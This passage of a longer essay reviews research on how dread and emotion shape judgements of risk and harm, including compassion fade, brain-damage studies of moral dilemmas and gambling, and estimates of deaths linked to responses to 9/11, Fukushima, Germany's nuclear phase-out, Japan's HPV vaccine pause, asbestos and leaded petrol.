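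Each of the 107 students in the next experiment saw appeals for one, two and eight children. Their average donation was 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. Electrodes on their faces recorded the most activity in the muscle used for smiling when they saw one child. Students with more of this activity also tended to give more.

Pleasant feelings faded, such as warmth towards a child or satisfaction at being able to help, but unpleasant feelings did not. In the experiment with electrodes, activity in a muscle associated with negative feeling was highest for eight children, though the trend was not statistically significant. These results are therefore poor evidence that dread fades as the number of victims rises. They show more directly that people enjoy helping one child more than helping several.

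In another experiment, students making hypothetical donations offered 31.8 kronor to one child, 20.0 to eight unrelated children and 32.1 to the same eight children presented as a family. This may be encouraging for Jonas, who asked people to fear for humanity as a whole, but the family received only about as much as a single child. Seeing many people as one group can keep concern from falling as the number of people rises without making it grow.

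Västfjäll and colleagues also tested choices about deaths. They told 559 American students that a train carrying toxic chemicals had derailed, and offered two plans, each with two equally likely outcomes. The first would kill either 40 or 60 people. The second would kill either 150 people or nobody, and about half the students chose it. In another version, the second plan would kill either 150 people or one named engineer, whose photograph the students saw. Only 34% chose the second plan in this version, and one student wrote, "One specific death made it seem all too real." The plan's expected deaths had risen only from 75 to 75.5.

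The photograph may have moved the students, but the engineer's death also removed the chance that nobody would die, which many of them had found attractive. Either way, adding one death led more students to choose the plan with fewer expected deaths, although the 150 had not persuaded them.

Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, argues that the ordinary flattening curve is already incoherent, because people who follow it strongly protect a life when it is the only one at risk but neglect the same life in a larger tragedy. He and his colleagues think feeling may eventually collapse when the victims become "a statistic". *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* distinguishes this collapse from flattening and says it happens in some cases. The collapse at large numbers is a proposal, since Västfjäll and his colleagues tested responses to no more than eight children.

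Someone who pictures a single family after a reactor accident can learn what kind of loss the survivors would suffer, such as the loss of a home or a child. But if they imagine more and more families, their feeling will not grow in proportion to the number. This is a problem for a method that relies on feeling, and they have to use arithmetic to judge the scale of the loss.

### Does dread change what people do?

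ABC's 1983 television film *The Day After* depicts a nuclear war with Russia that destroys the city of Lawrence, Kansas. President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David more than a month before the broadcast. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*).

The film clearly moved Reagan, but he concluded that America must do everything it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war, which was already his policy. Gizmodo, which reprints the entry, says he thought the film confirmed his tough approach to the Soviet Union. Opponents of nuclear weapons could have watched the same scenes with equal dread and concluded that America should disarm. Both sides thought the destruction of Lawrence would be terrible, but they disagreed about how to prevent it, and the film contained no evidence about which policy would work.

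Reagan's diary entry is weak evidence that the film influenced the arms treaty he signed with the Soviet Union in 1987. He wrote the entry four years before the treaty, and in it he saw no need to change course. The entry also doesn't show how the film affected the public.

The evidence about fear is more systematic in public health, where campaigners often use "fear appeals", messages that describe a threat and then recommend a way to avoid it, such as getting vaccinated. According to a leading theory, the extended parallel process model, a frightened person may deal with the danger by following the advice or deal only with the fear by resisting the message. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* cites a meta-analysis which found that health messages built on this theory had positive effects on behaviour.

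*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved people's attitudes to vaccination and their intention to get vaccinated. In the only study that measured behaviour, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the fear appeal made no difference to how many got vaccinated. One such result doesn't show that fear appeals fail, but they can't be assumed to work just because people say they intend to get vaccinated.

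*How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease were more persuasive than messages about the harm of not preventing it. This is only indirect evidence about fear, because a message can mention a loss without frightening anyone. Researchers have argued about fear appeals for decades. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, health organisations also disagree, with the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favouring them and the Drug Free Action Alliance considering them ineffective.

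Even if fear appeals work for vaccination, the result may not carry over to catastrophes. A person afraid of tetanus can get an injection, which protects them whatever anyone else does. Most people who watched *The Day After* could do nothing comparable about nuclear war, and had to rely on governments that disagreed about what would prevent it.

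## How do people with impaired emotions judge harm and take risks?

Participants in the studies of imagination and dread could presumably feel afraid. Researchers have also studied people who lost part of their capacity for emotion through brain damage but kept their intelligence. These people are the closest examples of people who judge without dread. Some studies test whether they would harm one person to save several, and others test whether they accept bets that most people refuse. The two sets of findings need to be assessed separately, because the same kind of injury can make someone's moral judgements look coolly rational and also make them lose steadily at cards.

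### Dilemmas after prefrontal damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain near the midline, helps to produce emotions, especially social ones such as guilt and compassion. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six people with damage to this region on both sides. Four had suffered a burst blood vessel and two had had tumours removed, all as adults. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143, and people with such damage generally still know the ordinary moral rules. But a psychologist who did not know the study's hypotheses rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Most people sweat slightly when they see disturbing pictures, but none of the six responded normally.

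The researchers compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve people whose brain damage lay outside the areas important for emotion. Everyone read 50 scenarios and said whether they would take a certain action to achieve a certain result. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 were "personal" dilemmas with more emotionally charged actions, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

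The three groups gave similar answers to the non-moral scenarios and the impersonal dilemmas. In the personal dilemmas, the odds of approving the action were 2.8 times as high for patients as for healthy participants, and 3.3 times as high as for participants with other brain damage. According to Bower's news report on the study, *Feeling Right from Wrong*, the patients chose the greater good in about half of their answers to these dilemmas, compared with about a quarter for the other groups.

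The whole difference came from 13 of the 21 personal dilemmas, which divided the comparison groups or took them longer to answer. In one of these, a parent can smother a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding a group of people in hiding. Nearly everyone in the comparison groups gave the same answer to the other eight, such as one in which a parent can abandon a baby to escape the burden of caring for it. Like healthy people, the patients rejected the action in all eight, although a separate group of healthy people had rated these actions about as emotional as those in the other 13.

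Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible. When only the first rule applies, people can follow it and give the usual answer without feeling much. When the two conflict, horror at the act makes most people less willing to approve of it, and the patients felt less horror. The study is evidence that emotion helps to produce the usual answer in hard cases, but it can't show whether that answer is right. It is also evidence against the strong claim that people must feel an emotion at the time to recognise a wrong.

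The study had only six patients, and their difference from the healthy group was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04 for all the personal dilemmas). However, in each of the 13 hard dilemmas, a larger share of the patients than of either comparison group approved the action. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* reports that other researchers have found the same tendency in patients with prefrontal damage and in people with a dementia that affects the frontal lobes.

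### Greene and Moll on what the patients lost

Joshua Greene, whose brain-imaging research Roeser criticised, thinks his dual-process theory explains these results. According to the theory, automatic emotional responses drive the judgement that killing one person to save several is wrong, while more controlled reasoning drives the opposite judgement. In *Why are VMPFC Patients More Utilitarian?* (2007), he argued that the patients' injury had weakened their emotional response, so their judgements came from reasoning.

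The neuroscientists Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza thought this account was too simple, because the patients had not lost all emotion. In another study, Koenigs and a colleague had people with the same kind of damage play the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. A player who reasoned only about money would accept a small offer, since a little is better than nothing, but the patients refused unfair offers more often than other people did. In *Response to Greene* (2007), Moll and de Oliveira-Souza propose that the damage impairs guilt and compassion but spares anger and indignation, which depend on a different part of the prefrontal cortex. On this view, the patients approve of sacrificing someone because they feel less for the victim, and their reasoning need not be any stronger than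 other people's.

Both sides agree that the patients lacked a feeling that holds most people back, but they disagree about why the patients say yes. The patients' refusal to harm anyone in the eight easier dilemmas suggests that they wanted a reason for doing harm, which fits Greene's theory. Their anger in the Ultimatum Game fits Moll's better. Koenigs and colleagues explain this anger by saying that the patients usually feel little but control frustration badly when provoked.

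Healthy people seem to come to approve of sacrificing one person to save several in two different ways. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* cites evidence that people with greater working memory are more likely to approve, as Greene would expect. As its title states, people with little concern for others are also more likely to approve. An official who calmly accepts a plan that will kill a thousand people may have weighed the alternatives carefully or may not care about the deaths, and we can't tell which from the decision alone.

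Psychopathy gives some reason to think that people may approve of sacrificing one person to save others because harm troubles them less, rather than because they care more about the general good. Greene and Young (2020), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, describe studies in which imprisoned psychopaths had weaker brain responses to other people's distress. Researchers have also found that people with psychopathy approve of such sacrifices more often, although few would credit them with unusual concern for the general good. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* reports that people who approve of sacrificing someone in these dilemmas are no more willing than others, and sometimes less willing, to give money to the distant poor or to treat foreigners and compatriots alike. It also reports that people who donated a kidney to a stranger had a larger right amygdala than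 other people and were better at recognising fear in faces, whereas psychopathy is associated with a smaller amygdala and difficulty recognising fear.

Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, is also associated with greater approval of sacrificing one person to save others. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* attributes this to weaker concern for the victim. Like the studies of psychopathy, this research compares people who differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of a missing emotion as well as studies of brain injury can.

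### The opposite result after amygdala damage

Van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) found in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* that people with damage to part of the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that is important for fear, were less willing to sacrifice one person for many. This suggests that reduced emotion does not always make people more willing to do so. The study included five people in a rural part of South Africa with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a genetic disorder that had damaged the basolateral part of the amygdala on both sides. They were compared with eleven healthy people from the same area, matched for age, IQ, religion and social background. Both groups answered the 50 scenarios from the 2007 study, translated into Afrikaans.

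In dilemmas about sacrificing a life, the patients approved 61 percentage points less often than the healthy people, and the two groups' individual approval rates did not overlap. All the healthy people would have diverted a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but none of the patients would. Ten of the eleven healthy people and none of the patients approved of a test that kills one person but leads to a vaccine that saves millions. However, more than half of the patients were willing to encourage the use of a vaccine that would protect many people and make a few ill, where nobody had to harm an identifiable person.

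The patients understood that five people would die if they refused to divert the trolley. When the researchers asked why they had refused, all but one said that the sacrifice was too distressing, and that it "hurts too much". They evidently had strong feelings about the person they would have to kill. Van Honk and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways of valuing an action. People learn from experience that some kinds of act are bad, and they can also judge a particular act by working out its consequences. The researchers think the second way depends on the basolateral amygdala, so damage there leaves the aversion to the act itself unopposed.

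If this explanation is right, the emotional parts of the brain help make distant outcomes matter to people, as well as producing a reaction against the act. That would support Jonas's view that people had to summon a feeling for distant victims. But it is only an explanation of five people's answers, and the researchers treat the interviews with caution.

*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region needed for memory and for imagining scenes. The patients were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person to save others, and their skin responses showed that the dilemmas aroused them more. Perhaps someone who has trouble picturing the five people on the track reacts mainly to the one they would have to kill.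 But other studies of hippocampal patients have had conflicting results.

Roeser confuses the amygdala with the prefrontal cortex. This matters because patients with prefrontal damage approve of sacrifice more often than healthy people, while these patients with amygdala damage approve of it less often. Knowing that some emotion is missing is therefore not enough to safely predict how a judge without dread would decide. We would also need to know which feelings remain and whether the judge still cares about outcomes.

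Later research suggests that the amygdala patients are not simply too tender-hearted. In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025) found that generosity fell more steeply in people with this damage as the recipient became more distant, from a close friend to a stranger. Differences in empathy did not explain the result. Most victims of a future catastrophe are strangers, so this kind of damage could make someone care less about them without making that person callous towards friends.

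### Losing at cards

Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues created the Iowa Gambling Task to find out why patients with prefrontal damage kept making bad decisions in daily life despite normal intelligence. A player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how many draws there will be. As *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* explains, two decks pay an average of $100 a card and the other two pay $50, but some cards also carry losses. Ten cards from a high-paying deck bring in $1,000 and lose $1,250, while ten from a low-paying deck bring in $500 and lose $250. Players can learn this only by drawing cards.

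At first, both healthy people and patients preferred the decks with larger payments. According to *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, the healthy players gradually moved to the better decks, while the patients stayed with the bad ones. Healthy players also began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck. *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making* reports that the patients showed no such anticipation and kept choosing the bad decks, even though they said they knew about the higher risks and lower returns.

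Damasio explains these results with his somatic marker hypothesis. When something goes well or badly, the body reacts, and the brain stores a link between the situation and the reaction. When a similar situation comes up, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex triggers the same kind of emotion, which makes an option feel good or bad. The brain can bypass the body through what *Unconscious knowledge* calls the "as-if body loop", so the body doesn't have to react each time. People with damage to this region can't form or use these links properly, so the bad decks never start to feel bad to them.

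Bechara and his colleagues had claimed that healthy players start choosing the better decks before they know which ones are better. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland tested this by questioning players in more detail during the game. They found that players who chose well could usually say which decks were better. If so, these players could have relied on what they knew, and the experiment gives no reason to think an unconscious feeling guided them. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* lists further criticisms. For example, it is unclear whether the emotional reactions come before the choices or result from them, and healthy people use quite different strategies.

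Defenders of the somatic marker hypothesis reply that the markers need not be unconscious and are not meant to replace reasoning. That reply is reasonable, but it gives up the hypothesis's most striking claim, that the body registers something before the person is aware of it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* objects to the role the hypothesis gives the body. On Damasio's account, the brain evaluates an event before the body reacts, so it is hard to see why the decision should depend on the body.

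Maia and McClelland's criticism mainly concerns fear as a source of information and leaves open whether fear provides a motive. If the patients really knew that the bad decks were bad and drew from them anyway, they lacked whatever turns such knowledge into action. Anders said much the same of people who know about the atomic bomb but don't feel the danger. A more mundane explanation is that the damage makes it hard to abandon a choice that paid well at first. Someone with that problem would do badly in the game whether or not fear contributes to good decisions.

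The patients also have difficulties outside card games. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reports that people who lose emotional capacities through brain damage typically lose their jobs and friends. This is strong evidence that the damage harms them, but an impaired sense of danger may not be the reason, because keeping a job depends on many other abilities.

### Bets that other people refuse

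Most people refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $150, although it is worth $25 on average. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), Shiv, Loewenstein, Damasio, Bechara and colleagues asked whether patients with impaired emotions would accept favourable bets more readily.

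They tested 15 such patients. Eight had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial region, four to areas that register the state of the body, and only three to the amygdala. All 15 had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task. The comparison groups were 19 healthy people and seven patients with damage outside the emotional areas. Each participant received $20 and had 20 chances to bet a dollar on a coin toss. They lost the dollar if they lost the toss and received $2.50 if they won, so each dollar bet returned $1.25 on average. Someone who bet every time had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

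The patients with impaired emotions bet in 84% of rounds, the healthy people in 58% and the other patients in 61%. All three groups bet at similar rates at first, but the healthy people and the other patients bet less as the game went on. After a loss, healthy people bet in 41% of rounds, compared with 85% for the patients with impaired emotions. The patients with impaired emotions also earned more, averaging $25.70 against $22.80 for healthy people.

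The earnings exaggerate the patients' advantage because they depended partly on luck. With average luck, someone who bet as often as the patients would finish with about $24.20, and someone who bet as often as the healthy people would finish with about $22.90. How often people bet is a better measure of their decisions, and the patients clearly did better on it. Each of the 20 rounds put only a dollar at stake, so there was little reason for caution.

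Shiv and colleagues also retell a story from Damasio about a patient with ventromedial damage who was driving on an icy road. Other drivers panicked, braked and skidded. He remembered not to brake on ice and drove across safely. In both the story and the coin tosses, the right response was already known and fear could only interfere with it. On the Iowa task, players have to discover the odds from their own losses. Shiv and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why the patients did well on the coin tosses and badly on the Iowa task, but they had no evidence that it does.

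A loss on a coin toss contains no information about the next toss, so it is sensible to ignore it, but a loss from an unfamiliar deck is a warning. If the patients respond less to all losses, they will do well with coin tosses and badly with unfamiliar decks. Technological risks are usually more like the decks, because a leak or a near miss may reveal an unknown fault. An operator who stayed as calm after three leaks as those patients did after three lost tosses would be dangerous, unless a rule required the plant to shut down.

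Every bet in the experiment was a good one, so the results can't show whether the patients recognised good bets or would have accepted almost anything. De Martino and colleagues (2010) offer some evidence in *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion*. They gave two people with damage to the amygdala on both sides a range of gambles with possible gains and losses. Both were far less loss-averse than matched healthy people, but still responded normally to changes in the gambles' expected value and risk. They didn't gamble indiscriminately, and seem to have lost only the extra weight that most people give to losses.

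This is the most favourable result for someone who judges risk without dread, since it suggests that a person can lose an emotional bias and still take account of the odds. But it comes from two people, and researchers still disagree about how important the amygdala is for loss aversion. *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion* (Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues, 2010) also studied two people with amygdala damage, who gambled more than healthy people but were still swayed by whether a choice was described as a possible gain or loss. So not every bias that looks emotional disappears when the amygdala is damaged.

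### Losing emotions early in life

The six patients in the 2007 study had normal emotions until adulthood. By then they had often been punished, forgiven and ashamed, and after the damage they could still use the rules they had learned. Children who suffer the same damage have had far fewer such experiences. In *Arrested development*, Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014) used 50 scenarios of the same kind to test people who had suffered ventromedial damage at 16 or younger.

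The difference appeared in simple cases where someone could gain by breaking a moral rule. People with early damage approved of such acts more often than healthy people, while people injured as adults rarely approved of them. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) gives the example of someone injured early in childhood who thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss. Approval was highest among those injured before age five and lower among those injured during their school years.

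The researchers' explanation is that the region lets children learn from experience that selfish acts are unpleasant. A child who grabs a toy sees the other child cry and perhaps gets a scolding. If this doesn't make the child feel bad, the rule against grabbing may remain just something adults say. *Arrested development* concerns judgements about imaginary cases, but *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two young adults with ventromedial damage from early childhood who lacked empathy and behaved amorally in real life.

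If this explanation is right, the calm moral knowledge of people injured as adults depends on emotions they used to have. Similarly, someone who has gone blind can still describe the colour of their house. The good judgement of people injured as adults in simple cases does not show that a person who had never felt guilt or fear would judge equally well.

But the people with early damage had learned that others matter. They usually approved of breaking a rule to help someone, such as lying to save people from physical harm. Their judgement differed when another person's welfare conflicted with their own interests. A judge with nothing to gain from a decision would not face that conflict, so the finding gives more reason to worry about a plant owner who feels no dread than about an outside assessor who feels none. The finding also doesn't isolate the effect of fear, because early damage impairs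 guilt and empathy too, and either may be more important for learning not to harm one's boss.

### From coin tosses to rare disasters

Brain damage that takes away fear usually impairs other abilities too. *Understanding Emotions* reports that people with amygdala damage are worse at recognising social emotions such as guilt in others, and that some judge strangers unusually approachable. If such a person were content to live beside the rare-disaster plant, the reason could be a lack of dread, too much trust in the operator or a failure to notice that the neighbours were worried.

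The tasks also leave out small probabilities. In most of the moral dilemmas the outcomes are certain, and in Shiv's experiment the chance of losing was one half. Players in the Iowa task learn about losses by experiencing them, which would be nearly impossible with a danger as rare as an accident at the rare-disaster plant. If each card had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the player, about 99% of players would draw all 100 cards without being ruined. Both healthy people and patients would have to learn to fear such a card by being told about it and imagining it, rather than from experience. None of these experiments tested how patients respond to a danger they know only from a description.

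Healthy people's caution was a mistake in this game because the bets were favourable, they could lose at most $20, and they could recover from one lost toss on the next. The same caution might not be a mistake if a single loss could destroy a town, because no later round could make up for it.

Researchers could study the missing case more directly by repeating Philips and colleagues' experiment on medicines and money with people who have amygdala damage. If dread made the Belgian students neglect the odds of side effects, these patients should treat the two kinds of choice more alike. The patients could also estimate the chance of an accident at each of the two power plants, then say which plant they would accept. Patients who gave accurate estimates and still refused the rare-disaster plant would show that someone can take a catastrophe seriously without dreading it. If patients gave the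 same estimates but didn't care which plant was built, the result would be harder to interpret, because a careful calculation of expected deaths also leads to indifference.

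## How many people have been harmed by fear of catastrophe, and how many by too little of it?

The experiments on brain damage put a few dollars or some imaginary lives at stake. Outside the laboratory, people have died because others were afraid or because nobody with the power to act was afraid enough. These deaths are harder to count than the victims of an accident, because each figure is the difference between the deaths that happened and a guess at how many would have happened if people had responded differently. Fear may also have been only one cause of the response. Governments also act for political reasons, and sometimes out of a caution that a calm adviser would have recommended.

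### Road deaths after September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people in the United States, including 256 aboard the four hijacked airliners. Many Americans then avoided flying, and passenger miles were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier and 12% lower in December. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suspected that some of those who avoided flying had driven instead and died on the road.

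Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, found that driving in the United States grew unusually fast in the year after the September 11 attacks. In the eight months before the attacks, Americans drove 0.9% more than a year earlier, which was normal growth. Over the next twelve months the increase was about 3%, with the largest rise on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic. Growth then fell back to 0.5%. Gigerenzer also compared each month's fatal crashes with the average for 1996 to 2000, adjusted slightly because 2001 had already been a little worse than average. In the year from October 2001, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that comes to 1,595 deaths, six times the number of people aboard the hijacked planes.

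Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, allowed for weather, road conditions and long-term trends, and estimated that the attacks led to about 2,170 driving deaths. Their total is fairly close to Gigerenzer's, but the timing differs. They attribute 344 deaths a month in late 2001 to the attacks, about three times as many as Gigerenzer's figures imply for those months.

Neither estimate follows individual travellers, and nobody knows how many of the dead had given up a flight. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a critique of an earlier article by Gigerenzer, argues that his design could not test his hypothesis. Its title raises the possibility of an "ecological fallacy", the mistake of inferring what individuals did from totals for a whole population. A rough calculation also suggests that extra driving explains only part of the rise. Americans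 drove about 2.8 trillion miles a year at the time, with about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, two per cent more driving would cause about 840 deaths, roughly half of Gigerenzer's estimate. Stress may have made people drive worse, or some of the rise may have been unrelated to the attacks.

Fear was probably the main reason people switched to cars, since no government told them to, but new security checks had also made flying slower. Driving increased most in states with a lot of highway per inhabitant, and closeness to New York mattered less. Gigerenzer contrasts this with Madrid, where bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in March 2004. Spaniards avoided trains for two months, but they did not drive more and road deaths fell, so the same fear did no measurable harm there.

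### Evacuation and dearer electricity after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. A research brief by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), based on *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, puts the deaths from the evacuation at 1,232 and the projected deaths from radiation at 130.

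Both figures are uncertain. Local authorities decide case by case whether the hardships of the disaster contributed to a death, and their count of such deaths in Fukushima prefecture has since passed 2,300. That count overstates the toll of the nuclear evacuation because it includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami. The radiation estimate comes from a 2012 model by John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson, which gave a range from about 15 deaths to more than 1,000. A United Nations scientific committee later concluded that any rise in cancer among residents would probably be too small to detect.

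Judging whether the evacuation was a mistake requires comparing the 1,232 deaths it caused with the radiation deaths it prevented, not with the 130 expected despite it. Ten Hoeve and Jacobson estimate that it prevented at most 245, so on these figures the evacuation still killed more people than it saved.

Even so, a calm adviser might well have recommended evacuation, because in the first days officials could not rule out a far larger release of radiation. Much of the harm came from the way people were evacuated. Staff moved frail hospital patients on long bus journeys with little medical care. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues found that residents of evacuated nursing homes died at 2.7 times the earlier rate, with large differences between homes, which suggests that better preparation would have saved many of them. Fear is more to blame for the harm in the years that followed, when people stayed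 away from places where the remaining radiation was low.

The accident also led Japan to stop all its reactors. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, electricity became more expensive, and households used less of it. Neidell and his colleagues found that more people then died in very cold weather. They estimated 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities that hold 28% of Japan's population. The brief concludes that, if the estimate applies to the whole country, higher prices probably caused more deaths than the accident did.

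The deaths in the cities alone are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from evacuation and radiation together, but extrapolating to the whole population gives about 4,600. Other parts of Japan have different winters, homes and heating, so the true figure could be well above or below that. The title of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), no longer mentions the precautionary principle.

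Fear can't be blamed for all these deaths. The tsunami had just shown that official safety standards were inadequate, which was a good reason to inspect other reactors. The government could also have helped poor households pay for heating. The estimate covers the whole shutdown, so it can't separate the effects of necessary inspections from those of closures that public fear prolonged.

### Coal in place of reactors in Germany

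Fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached much of Germany in 1986, and nuclear power remained controversial there. A coalition that included the Green Party later agreed to close all reactors by 2022. Angela Merkel's government then extended the life of the newer ones. After Fukushima, an estimated 250,000 people protested, and the government returned to a version of the older plan. Eight reactors closed in 2011, and the last three closed in April 2023.

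Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that the closures up to 2017 caused more than 1,100 deaths a year through added pollution. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, fuel prices, weather and power-plant output, and used it to predict what each plant would have produced with and without the closures. The phase-out removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied an extra 28.5 terawatt-hours, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. They converted the extra pollution into deaths using earlier estimates of the harm large coal plants do to health.

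They checked this with readings from air-quality monitors near the plants and found about half as much damage. This check counted only people who lived within 20 kilometres, so it probably missed some of the harm. They also considered whether the phase-out had encouraged Germany to build more wind and solar power. Allowing for that lowered the estimated cost of air pollution by only about an eighth.

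Later figures vary more. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022), the published version of the study, puts the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, down from about $12 billion in the working paper. According to *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022), this estimate uses data up to 2019, and most of the cost still comes from deaths. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues 2025) estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths in total, or fewer than 500 a year if spread over 2011 to 2023. The campaign group WePlanet (2026) claims 24,000 deaths by March 2026, but it assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost nuclear output until 2023. Jarvis and his colleagues found that imports and gas replaced about a third of it, so WePlanet's figure is probably too high.

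These deaths could still have been worth accepting if the closures had prevented a sufficiently likely disaster. Jarvis and his colleagues calculated that the closures would break even if Germany otherwise faced a one in three chance of an accident as costly as Fukushima. At $12 billion a year, closing the reactors early would cost about $250 billion over 21 years, and high estimates put the cost of Fukushima at $750 billion. They cite an estimate that the world has a 50% chance of an accident on that scale every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk over 21 years is at most about 1%. Even if the closures cost only €3 billion a year, the break-even chance would be nearly one in ten.

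Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* reports an objection from Mark Delucchi, a research scientist at Berkeley, who said everyone already knew that coal probably did more harm than nuclear power. He said the more important question was how much nuclear energy the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. Jarvis replied that the public debate had concentrated on prices and carbon emissions and paid little attention to air pollution. Delucchi's point limits what we can conclude from the study about future energy policy, but it doesn't reduce the number of deaths.

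Fear explains much of the timing, because nothing about German reactors had changed when the government reversed its policy. Jarvis and his colleagues suggest that people notice the danger of a reactor more easily than deaths from polluted air, which nobody can trace to a particular chimney. But in 2015, four years after the accident, a survey found 81% support for the phase-out, and many supporters also worried about nuclear waste. The deaths also depended on a choice about coal. Renewable sources grew by more than enough to replace the closed reactors, and a government determined to cut pollution could have done more to replace coal power.

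### HPV vaccination in Japan

The human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine prevents most cervical cancers. Japan added it to its national vaccination programme in April 2013. Newspapers and television were already reporting on girls who had suffered chronic pain and uncontrolled movements after vaccination, and in June the health ministry stopped actively recommending the vaccine. The vaccination rate fell from about 70% among girls born in the late 1990s to less than 1%.

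In a 2020 modelling study in *The Lancet Public Health*, Kate Simms and colleagues estimated that the collapse in Japan's HPV vaccination coverage between 2013 and 2019 would lead to 5,000 to 5,700 more cervical cancer deaths than if coverage had stayed at about 70%. The estimate covers the lifetimes of women born from 1994 to 2007. Most of these deaths are decades away, and later vaccination and screening can still prevent some of them.

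Parents here feared an injury to their own daughters rather than a catastrophe, but fear was clearly a cause. The injury was easy to picture, while the cancer was decades away. A short pause to investigate could have been sound caution, but the pause became much harder to defend after a survey of about 30,000 young women in Nagoya, published in 2018, found no link between the vaccine and the reported symptoms. The ministry did not resume its recommendation until 2022. By then, officials may have feared criticism more than the vaccine.

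### Asbestos, leaded petrol and a sea wall

The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, collects cases in which people feared a hazard too little, including asbestos. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its sharp dust was harming workers. In 1906 a doctor told a government committee about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people from his workroom. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but did not ban all asbestos until 1999.

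The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to a Dutch estimate in the first volume, a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 victims. At that time, researchers suspected but had not proved that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to asbestos at work, though earlier action would have prevented only some of them.

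The delay had other causes besides a lack of fear. Manufacturers had money at stake and hid evidence, and the workers who were afraid had little power. People also used asbestos because they dreaded fire, and that fear helped to conceal the danger of asbestos itself.

Leaded petrol frightened people at first. In 1924 five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died after the lead additive made them delirious, and several American cities banned the fuel. At a government conference in 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhausts would poison people too gradually for them to notice until it was everywhere. An official committee found no good grounds for a ban, manufacturers made their plants safer, and the alarm subsided. The workers' deaths had frightened people, but the slow poisoning of everyone else, which turned out to be far more harmful, had not. The case fits Jonas's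 warning about dangers with innocent beginnings.

Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme says the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year, a figure from a 2011 study by Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield. They extrapolated from limited data on lead levels and disease, so the estimate is good evidence of a very large harm but not of its exact size.

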